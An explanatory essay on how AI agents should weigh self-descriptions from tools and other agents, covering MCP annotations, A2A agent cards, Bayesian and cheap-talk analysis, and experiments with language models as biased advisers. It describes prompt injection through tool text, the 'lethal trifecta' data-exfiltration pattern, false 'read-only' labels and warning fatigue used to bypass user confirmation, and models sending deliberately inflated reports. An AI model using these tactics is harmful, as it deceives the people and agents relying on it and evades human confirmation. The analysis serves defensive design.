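# When AI agents should believe what other agents and tools say about themselves

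## What a self-description is and when it carries information

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Many of those steps use things that other people built, such as a search service, a database, a payment system, or another agent that takes on part of the work. The agent chooses among them largely by reading their providers' descriptions, and it cannot check most of that text before use. A self-description is anything a tool, service or agent states about its own identity, abilities, behaviour or intentions. The sender makes the claim, and the receiver decides whether to act on it. Economists and biologists studied such claims before software agents existed, in job applicants who describe their own skills and in harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. Much of their theory also applies to software agents.

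Suppose an agent needs an exchange rate and finds two tools, both listed as "reliable". One fetches live rates, while the other returns last week's. The agent has never used either tool, cannot see their code, and has to choose now.

An agent choosing a tool has almost no information about it beyond the text supplied with it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, point out that under the common protocols a language model sees only a tool's name, description and arguments. They gave two models pairs of tools with the same function, description and arguments. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 76.7% and zero. The models' choices depended on the order in which the tools were listed. Both models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently, but no model can tell from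 identical descriptions how two tools differ.

### Where agents meet self-descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools. A provider runs a server that offers the tools, and the application around the model acts as the client. The client requests the server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the client calls it. In the post announcing the July 2026 version, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

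Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry in the list contains a name, a tool description (the text in which the provider tells an agent what the tool does) and a schema for the inputs. A display title, icons, a schema for the outputs and annotations are optional. An annotation is a structured label, such as "read-only", that the provider sets on its own tool. A server may also send the model free-text guidance on how to use the server. The provider supplies all of this. The model can find and call tools on its own, though the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

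The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and a year later more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, skills and address, usually at a fixed path on its web domain. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* calls the card's contents a "self-description". A client learns nothing about the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan, and Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) attributes the protocol's design to that constraint.

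Google Cloud's documentation defines a skill on an agent's card as a set of actions that the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", and the agent's own publisher judges that likelihood. Publishers have a reason to write attractive skill descriptions, because agents that route work read them to decide which agent gets it. Ghumare finds the examples in the descriptions "closer to product copy than to documentation".

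A client can find tools and agents through a registry, which is a directory of them. It may consult one before a task starts or during the task, when it notices a need, as the Internet-Draft *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) describes. MCP has an official registry, still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers enter their own metadata, and the registry uses the internet's domain name system to verify namespaces, the prefixes under which they publish. The moderators describe themselves as lenient, and Model Context Protocol's moderation policy limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and "completely broken servers", so a tool that works badly can stay. A2A has no standard registry, and Ghumare leaves builders to buy or build their own index.

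An agent keeps describing itself after a client has chosen it. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that accepts a task sends back messages and status updates, including its own report that the task is completed. A client that asked for a contract summary receives a summary and the status "completed", but can't tell from either whether the summary is right.

Any of these texts can also contain hidden commands. Language models follow instructions in what they read and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, as the MCP maintainers warn in a post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This danger is separate because a command can work even if the model believes nothing in particular about the sender, while a false self-description harms only a receiver that believes it.

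### What the claims are about, and how they fail

The subject of a claim largely settles when, if ever, the receiver can find out whether it is true.

| Subject | Example | When the receiver can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider's name on an agent card | Before use, if there is outside proof, such as a signature from a known key |
| Ability | A skill on an agent card | After enough tasks whose answers the receiver knows |
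| Behaviour | A "read-only" annotation | On reading the code or watching the tool run, where either is possible |
| Intention | A shopping tool's note that "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity" | When the time comes |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the names clients and servers give for themselves are "self-reported" and unverified, and that they are suitable for display and debugging but not for security decisions. A2A lets publishers sign their cards. The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as identity verification, but Ghumare explains more precisely that a valid signature shows that nobody altered the card, and that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

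Claims about format are easy to check too. If an MCP tool declares an output schema, its results must fit the schema, and the client can test each one on arrival. This test can confirm that a weather tool returned a number in the temperature field, but not that the number is the temperature in New York, which is what the user cares about.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that all of today's protocols have this gap. An agent's true reliability on a class of tasks is a number between 0 and 1, but its advertisement is a single bit indicating whether the skill is listed. Mittal found no field in MCP tools or A2A cards for how often the results are right, which inputs reduce accuracy, what evidence supports the claim, or when the claim expires. The July 2026 version of MCP has since added an expiry time to tool lists. Clients can use it to decide when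 to fetch the list again, but fetching the list does not update the claims in it.

A self-description can be false in three ways. The plainest is a lie, where the sender knows better and gains from the receiver's mistake.

Honest error may be as common among language models, which judge their own competence poorly. In Mittal's example, a planning agent needs a summary of the indemnification clauses in a contract. It finds a second agent in a registry, which advertises this skill in good faith but runs on a smaller model that writes fluent legal prose without keeping track of which party indemnifies which. The second agent returns a well-organised but wrong summary, and the planner sees no error message. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". The paper argues its case without measurements, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

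Finally, a true statement can go stale. This happens on a small scale whenever a client works from a saved copy of a tool list. An MCP server should announce changes, but only subscribed clients receive the announcement. The larger problem is what Mittal calls drift, where a provider swaps the model behind a service without updating the description.

The cause of a false self-description matters a great deal for prevention, though not to a receiver it has already misled. Fines and bans deter lies but don't prevent an agent from being sincerely mistaken about itself. Lies also become more frequent as the reward for lying grows, while honest errors need not. Claims can also go stale even when the sender is honest, so they need an expiry date or a fresh test.

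### When a claim carries information

A claim carries information to the extent that good senders make it more often than bad ones. Call a tool good if it is as its listing describes it, and bad otherwise. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, then gives the receiver's belief after reading the claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{bad})}$$

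The left side is the posterior odds. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is what the receiver believed before reading, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose 70% of exchange-rate tools are good, so the prior odds that a given tool is good are 7 to 3. If every tool, good or bad, has "reliable" in its listing, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an agent's belief that the tool is good stays at 70%. If all the good tools use the word but only 20% of the bad ones do, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. The odds then rise to 35 to 3, and the belief to about 92%.

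The absence of a claim is also evidence. Suppose an agent starts out 70% confident that a tool is good, and that 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones make a certain claim. If the tool makes the claim, the probability that it is good rises to about 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 23%. A claim can also be evidence against a tool, if bad tools make it more often than good ones (a likelihood ratio below 1). For example, if 80% of bad tools and only 40% of good ones make a claim, hearing it lowers the probability from 70% to about 54%.

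A second adjective in a self-description adds less evidence than it seems to. A receiver who multiplies in a separate likelihood ratio for each of "reliable", "fast" and "secure" is assuming that the provider of a bad tool chooses each word independently. But a provider willing to write the first word falsely will usually write the other two as well, so the three words together give about as much evidence as one.

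Nobody publishes these frequencies, so the receiver has to estimate them. The numerator, how often good tools praise themselves, is seldom in doubt, because nearly all of them will where nothing discourages self-praise. The denominator, how often bad tools do the same, is harder to estimate. For deliberate lies, it depends on what a bad sender gains by lying and on what stops it. Moderation changes the prior instead: a registry that removes malware raises the probability that any remaining tool is good, but doesn't make the word "reliable" in a tool's description more informative.

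An agent should also trust a self-description less as it ages. If one good tool in twenty turned bad each month with no change to its listing, an agent that was 92% confident a tool was good when the listing was written should be only about 50% confident a year later.

Economists call it pooling when good and bad senders say the same thing, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. When the two say different things, so that the receiver can tell them apart, it is called separating. Real cases often fall between the two, like the one in which 20% of bad tools make the claim.

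Cheap talk is a claim that is free to make and that the receiver cannot check before acting. It can still carry information. A provider can put "exchange rates" in a tool's description as freely as "reliable", but it usually gains nothing from attracting agents that wanted the weather, so the receiver can believe the words "exchange rates". Economic theory gives an exact answer for how much information cheap talk can carry when the two sides want partly different things. Mittal's pessimism about agent markets rests on the worst case, in which every bad provider gains by copying the good ones.

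A costly signal is one that would leave a dishonest sender worse off for sending it. An index is a signal that nobody can fake because it is physically tied to the quality it shows. Computer networks offer a few indices, such as response time. A machine that answers a fresh question within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. A listing that gives the server's location as "nearby" is cheap talk.

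### When to act on a claim

How much to believe and what to do are separate questions. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, after the receiver has taken everything into account. Let G be the gain from acting on the claim if it is true and L the loss if it is false, both measured against what the receiver would otherwise do. Acting pays on average when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

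A traveller who wants a rough idea of a price loses about as much from a wrong rate as they gain from a right one. L then equals G and the threshold is 50%, so the agent's prior belief of 70% is enough to justify using the tool, even in the market where every tool is listed as "reliable" and the claim carries no information. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, so the agent should use the tool only if the claim has raised its belief from 70% to 92%. For a large bank transfer, L might be twenty times G. The threshold is then about 95%, so even an informative claim that raises the agent's belief to 92% is not enough.

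Delegation lowers p. In another of Mittal's examples, three agents in a chain each do their part correctly 85% of the time. If the final answer needs all three parts and the agents' errors are independent, it is right only about 61% of the time. When L is twice G, the threshold is 67%, so the chain's final answer falls below it even though each agent's own accuracy is above it.

When a claim is about safety, believing it if it is false can do far more harm than believing it if it is true does good. An agent that believes a "read-only" label may save its user one confirmation prompt, but if the label is false, it may delete the user's files. If losing the files would be as bad as answering a thousand prompts, the agent should skip the prompt only when it is more than 99.9% sure the label is true.

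## Safety labels that tools give themselves

Since March 2025, MCP has let providers set four yes/no annotations on a tool, including "read-only". A client can use them to treat a tool that looks up files differently from one that deletes them, before calling either.

| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | What a client should assume if it is missing | What a client might do on reading "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
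| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

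The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that change something. Deleting a file is idempotent, because deleting it again has no further effect, but charging a credit card is not.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things, may destroy data, has additional effects each time it runs and reaches outside systems. So a provider that departs from a default is always claiming that its tool is safer than the client would otherwise assume. A provider can also label its tool destructive, but a client that follows the defaults already assumes that.

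The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification requires clients to treat annotations as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's list of changes in that version, does not mention annotations. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is stricter than the specification and states that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

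### The dispute over untrusted labels

While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but that it was unclear "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable." In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title, though Hosmer was most concerned about labels that describe how a tool operates.

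The specification settled on a compromise, according to a March 2026 post by the maintainers on the Model Context Protocol blog. Every annotation is a hint that clients should distrust by default, but each client can decide how much weight to give it based on what the client knows about the server. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can base its policy on the labels. The maintainers call the same labels "informational at best" when they come from a server that someone found on the internet.

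This answers Spahr-Summers only for clients that already have a reason to trust the provider. Labels help these clients tell an honest provider's harmless tools from its dangerous ones. A client that knows nothing about the provider can only follow Hosmer's advice.

In the same post, the maintainers offered tentative questions for judging new labels. One is whether a label needs trust to be useful. A read-only label needs it, because a client that doesn't believe the label has no reason to skip the prompt. A title is useful without trust, since the worst outcome is a bad display name.

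Another question is whether the proposed label is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces a limit. The maintainers argue that if a label is valuable only when it is true, its proposer is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool. A read-only database account is such a contract, because a tool that uses it cannot delete records, however the tool is labeled.

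The existing read-only hint mainly lets a client skip a confirmation prompt, which is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers argue that hints can still help when some servers get them wrong, provided that software enforcing a security policy checks them against other signals. That is reasonable for a company's own servers, where most wrong labels will be mistakes, but it does little against a provider that deliberately mislabels a tool to avoid the prompt.

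### Warnings and reassurances

A client can act on the label "I may delete files" from any provider, but it can act on "I only read" only if it trusts the provider. The two claims differ in how much a false one would harm the user and in who would gain from it, although people in the dispute treat all the labels as one group.

If losing the files is as bad as answering a thousand prompts, as in the earlier comparison, the client should ask the user whenever the chance of losing them is above about 0.1%. Suppose one tool in a hundred would delete something the user wants to keep, and nine in ten of the harmless tools carry a read-only label. By Bayes' rule, the client should then skip the prompt for a labeled tool only if fewer than about 9% of the harmful tools carry the label too. Nothing in the protocol keeps that share low. A provider can set the label with one line of code, and malicious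 providers gain the most from a skipped prompt.

A false warning normally makes the user confirm one extra time. It also makes the tool slower to use and may put customers off, so few providers of harmless tools have a reason to post one. Suppose that 1% of the tools in a market are harmful. Suppose also that 30% of the harmful tools carry a warning, most of them from honest providers of tools that delete things, and that 1% of the harmless tools carry one by mistake. An agent that sees a warning can then raise its estimate that the tool is harmful from 1% to about 23%, without judging whether the provider is honest.

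The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance of harm only from 1% to about 0.7%, which is still seven times the level at which the client should ask. A client that asked only when it saw a warning would let through the 70% of harmful tools whose providers gave none.

In general, a claim against the sender's interest is believable even from a stranger, because the sender has no reason to make it if it is false. Under a version of this principle, courts in the United States may admit an absent witness's earlier statement if it exposed that person to a serious loss or to prosecution, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. The test is whether the sender would gain from being believed if the claim were false. For example, an airline's announcement of a delay is believable because the airline loses by announcing a real delay and would lose more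 by inventing one.

The stricter rule for programmers doesn't account for this difference. A client that followed it literally would disregard an unknown server's warning that a tool deletes files. Hosmer's position has the same defect. The defect is harmless in a client that follows the cautious defaults, since it would have asked the user anyway, but it matters in one that normally runs tools without asking.

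### Who gains from a false warning

The principle fails when someone profits from marking a tool as dangerous. A rival usually cannot write another provider's labels, but a gateway that passes on other people's tools can. If the gateway's owner also sells tools, it could mark competing tools as destructive and leave its own unmarked. An impostor could also publish under a competitor's name and mark those tools as destructive, unless signed identities prevent it.

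A saboteur may use a false warning just to stop an agent's work. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with no user present and asked it to delete a note through a test server. Codex refused the call because nobody could approve it. A false warning may therefore prevent an agent working overnight from completing its task. A client that knows of an equivalent tool would switch to it, so a rival that offers one could benefit from the false warning.

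A false warning does a user little harm only while such warnings are rare, because frequent warnings can wear the user out. A malicious provider could put warnings on twenty harmless tools, wait until the user approves every prompt without reading it, and then run a harmful tool. Participants in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), a meeting of a web standards group, raised a related worry about malicious pages that ask for the user's attention too often.

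### Proposals for new labels

The maintainers' post listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in production. Another was a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces, and the other three were single flags named unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

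The proposals exist partly because even a true label describes only one tool. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that content can trick the model into sending the data away. An email search tool can be correctly labeled read-only and still supply the private data. Several of the proposals aim to give clients enough information to notice when a session has all three abilities.

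None of the five proposals has entered the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up a group to work through the proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. Its agenda included the trust and governance proposals, both still drafts, but not the three for single flags. A late November copy of the protocol's index of proposals lists only accepted or final ones, and none is for annotations. This need not mean the missing proposals were rejected. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant, and its author can revive it by finding one.

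New labels have come faster in WebMCP, a related interface through which websites offer tools to agents in the browser. At the May 2026 meeting, the W3C group debated whether it was most useful to label actions as "reversible", "destructive" or "consequential". Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but the members found a calendar invitation to other people harder to classify. Even an honest provider could mislabel such a tool. One participant, Johann, objected to putting the label in free text because it was meant for the software around the model, in a setting where "we trust the model less".

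By September, Chrome for Developers (2026) was advising websites to set consequentialHint on tools that book travel or transfer money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. It also recommended untrustedContentHint for tools that return text written by users or outsiders. Both are warnings, so an agent can heed them on a site it has never visited, but it can't safely rely on such a site's read-only label, which the advice also covers. agent-browser, browser software for AI agents, suitably prevents any label supplied by a page from bypassing the host's own confirmation policy.

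### What clients do with the labels

Many tools have no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) examined a random sample of 195 servers from the official registry and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. On every server with tools, either all of the tools had annotations or none did.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in July 2026 and found that 74.0% set at least one of the four hints. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. A label filled in by a template is weak evidence that anyone considered the particular tool. Only 3.1% of all the tools had a label saying they could do something destructive.

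Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source hosts, meaning the applications that run the model and forward its calls, together with the kits for building them, to see how they use these labels. By default, 32 had no approval step. Seven prompted for approval before ordinary calls, though VS Code skipped the prompt for tools marked read-only. One host left the decision to a language model. Only Codex CLI used the labels as its general rule, prompting unless a tool was marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed to the outside world. Marking a tool as destructive had no effect on 39 of the 41 hosts.

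So the warning is almost unused, even though a client could safely believe it from any source. According to MCP's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as unwanted interruptions and rely on sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, while companies want more labels than MCP now has.

Clients that do rely on labels seldom take into account how trustworthy the provider is. According to the maintainers' March post, most trust all installed servers equally. But installation is weak evidence that the provider labelled every tool correctly. It shows that the user wants what the server offers, and the user has often read little more than the server's own listing, which is also an unverified self-description. The server may also add new tools after the user installs it.

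Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool could run without a person's approval. If every application followed the cautious defaults and prompted unless a tool's label said it was read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also see more prompts for tools that are not destructive. Among tools that an automatic search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

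The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. The figure is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when the count includes tools the search had missed. Some of these labels may be right, because the language models that classified the tools counted some reversible actions as destructive. The study assumed that servers were honest and did not try to separate lies from mistakes.

These rates were measured when so few hosts acted on a "read-only" label that a false one gained a provider almost nothing. If hosts adopted the rule, the label would let a tool skip the prompt, which would give dishonest providers a reason to use it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients demote or disable a tool that departs from its declared behaviour. This would penalise false labelling, but only after someone had detected it.

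## A biased adviser whose words cost nothing

A provider that puts a false "read-only" label on a harmful tool wants the opposite of what its user wants. More often, sender and receiver want nearly the same thing. For example, an agent that repairs software may tell a client how hard a bug it can fix. It doesn't want bugs far beyond its ability, because it earns nothing from a failed repair. But harder bugs pay more, so it wants slightly harder ones than the client thinks best. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a receiver can learn from such a sender, whose words are cheap talk.

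### Why exact reports fail

Let x be the agent's true ability, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent knows x. It sends the client a message, and the client then chooses a, the difficulty of the bug it hands over. The client wants a to equal x. The agent wants a to equal x + b, where b is its bias, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of its miss:

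$$\text{client's loss}=(a-x)^2,\qquad\text{agent's loss}=(a-x-b)^2$$

Losses are squared, so a miss twice as large makes the loss four times as large. A client that is unsure of x therefore does best to choose the average of the values it still thinks possible. If it knows nothing about x, it hands over a bug of difficulty 0.5.

Suppose b is 0.12 and the client takes every number at face value. An agent with ability 0.50 will report 0.62 and get the bug it wants. The client can foresee this and subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the agent will report 0.74 and get the same bug. Farrell and Rabin's survey of the theory, *Cheap Talk* (1996), gives the general rule that if the listener discounts every claim by c, the speaker adds b + c to the truth.

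No other set of messages solves this problem. If the client could work out every ability exactly from the messages, an agent with ability 0.50 would send the message meant for ability 0.62, and that message would no longer reveal the sender's ability.

### Why vague reports can work

Farrell and Rabin point out that the pessimistic argument rests on the false assumption that talk must be precise to mean anything. If the client recognises only a few broad claims, the agent can exaggerate only by a large amount, which may not be worth doing.

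Suppose the agent can say either "basic", for abilities below 0.26, or "advanced", for the rest. A client that hears "basic" picks a bug at the middle of the lower interval, 0.13, and one that hears "advanced" picks a bug at the middle of the upper interval, 0.63. An agent with ability 0.20 wants a bug of difficulty 0.32. Saying "basic" gets it a bug that is 0.19 too easy, while saying "advanced" gets it one that is 0.31 too hard, so it truthfully says "basic". An agent with ability 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it truthfully says "advanced". An agent with ability exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both difficulties the client might pick, so it doesn't care which word it uses.

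This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. A split at the middle of the scale would not be an equilibrium, because the two actions would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and every agent with an ability between 0.38 and 0.50 would falsely say "advanced".

The same reasoning gives the intervals for any bias. Let the boundaries be $t_0=0$, $t_1$, and so on up to $t_N=1$, and let each message name one interval. The client picks the midpoint of the interval it hears. An agent exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise agents close to it would lie. The action it wants, $t_j+b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

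$$t_j+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. In the example, b is 0.12 and the interval lengths are 0.26 and 0.74, a difference of 0.48.

The growing lengths limit how many intervals fit. If the first has length $\ell$, then N of them have a total length of $N\ell+2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

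$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil-\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For b = 0.12 the expression inside them is about 1.60, so the maximum is two. Three intervals would need 1.44, which is more than the whole scale.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Where they split | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
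| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the client's average loss. Even a small bias destroys a lot of information. An agent that wants bugs rated only one hundredth harder than the client does can make at most seven different claims.

Modest claims are also more precise than boasts. With a bias of 0.04, the lowest claim narrows the agent's ability to a range 0.01 wide, while the highest narrows it only to a range covering almost half the scale.

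Vagueness hurts the agent as much as the client, because in any of these equilibria the agent's average loss is the client's plus b². With a bias of 0.12 and two words, the agent's loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the client always learned the truth. The agent would therefore gain if it could commit to honesty before learning its own ability, for instance by putting its reputation at risk. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns its information, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences move closer together. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

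### Babbling

There is always an equilibrium with a single interval, which economists call babbling, where the message conveys no information. The client ignores the message because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows, and the agent has no reason to make it informative because the client would ignore it anyway.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes babbling as the only equilibrium when the two sides' incentives diverge. In the model above, that is true only for biases of 0.25 or more. Below that, the two sides could babble or use any number of intervals up to the maximum, and the model doesn't determine which.

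If the bias is zero, the agent loses whenever the client is wrong about the agent, so it has no reason to misreport and the client can believe an exact number. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for two parties who share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two language models that both know English can do the same. If one learns nothing from the other's claim, it will usually be because it understands the claim but has reason to doubt it.

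### Claims a sender wants believed only if they are true

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the role of incentives with a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two equally likely. In the first version, Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from what she says. Its best choice is to give her the undemanding job every time. If Sally's ability is high, she misses out on the job that suits her because she would have made the same claim if it were low.

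A claim is self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. The receiver can check each condition separately. The words "exchange rates" in a tool's description normally meet both conditions, but "most accurate exchange rates" fails the second, because the sender might want the receiver to believe it even if it were false.

Claims about intentions need one more test, because being believed can change what the sender wants to do. A claim is self-committing if the sender has a reason to carry it out once the receiver believes it. Suppose two coding agents share a project, and one announces that it is about to edit the payment module. The announcing agent wants the other to keep out of that module only if it plans to work there, and if the other does keep out, it has good reason to go ahead. The other agent can therefore believe the announcement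 without knowing whether the sender is honest.

A promise to cooperate often passes only one of the tests. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same. It isn't self-signaling, because a hunter who has already decided on rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other believes the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that in practice talk would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate.

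### Language models in the sender's role

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the biased sender. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They tested eight models at five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording, and logged 39,569 calls. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B.

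The receiver was a statistical program rather than another model. It learned from the logged messages which ones went with which true states, then used each message to estimate the state. The researchers scored how informative the messages were from 0, where a message doesn't help estimate the state, to 1, where it always identifies which twentieth of the scale contains the state.

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Most in any Crawford-Sobel equilibrium |
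|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies. As the theory predicts, the amount of information fell as the adviser's bias grew, but it stayed far above the predicted level.

The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias instead of becoming vague. When the state was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, the typical message was 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The messages were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or told it that honesty was important.

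In theory, senders cannot sustain a strategy of shifting every report by a constant amount, and in the experiment it gained them nothing. The receiving program learned the offset and subtracted it to recover the true state.

### Could the models have played strategically?

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. None of the four non-reasoning models exceeded 0.5%. These figures come from reading the intervals directly in the text. The first version of the receiving program had misread them, classing GPT-5.5 as using only two intervals when it was stating the seven-interval solution to six decimals.

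Naming the right intervals doesn't prove that a model worked them out, since the formula is standard and very probably in the training data. As a check, the researchers gave a false hint with two intervals too many, a number that cannot fit on the scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named a true interval in 9 to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. So after the correct hint, GPT-5.5 may have been computing the answer, or it may just have been fitting a remembered pattern to the number it received.

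Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but don't use it unprompted. This describes the behaviour fairly, but the models had no reason to be vague in this experiment. A receiver that has learned a sender's habits can correct for constant exaggeration but can't recover what a vague message leaves out. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

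The results also don't show that the models were honest. At every bias above zero, nearly all the numbers they sent were false. Truth plus bias is the best lie to tell a receiver who takes numbers at face value, because it produces exactly the action the sender wants. The prompts said that the receiver would read the message and choose an action, but not whether it knew the bias. So the models may have been trying to mislead a receiver they assumed was gullible, and failed only because it wasn't.

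### People also reveal too much

Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory with human subjects. As the theory predicts, senders passed on less information as their interests diverged from the receiver's, and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders consistently overcommunicated, revealing more of the truth than the theory allows.

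Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same with Taiwanese subjects in a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. Behaviour in the simpler game came closer to equilibrium, which suggests that some of the excess arises because the best strategy is hard to work out. They sorted their subjects by how many steps ahead each seemed to think. A sender who thinks one step ahead expects the receiver to believe the literal message, and so exaggerates by exactly as much as it wants the receiver to overestimate, much as the language models did. Farrell and Rabin, looking at earlier experiments, suggest a different cause, which is that some people tell the truth even when it is against their interests.

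Receivers make the opposite mistake when they know a sender's incentives but still trust its message too much. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* calls this credulity. It gives senders a reason to exaggerate plainly, because credulous receivers will believe them.

### Can a client believe an AI sender?

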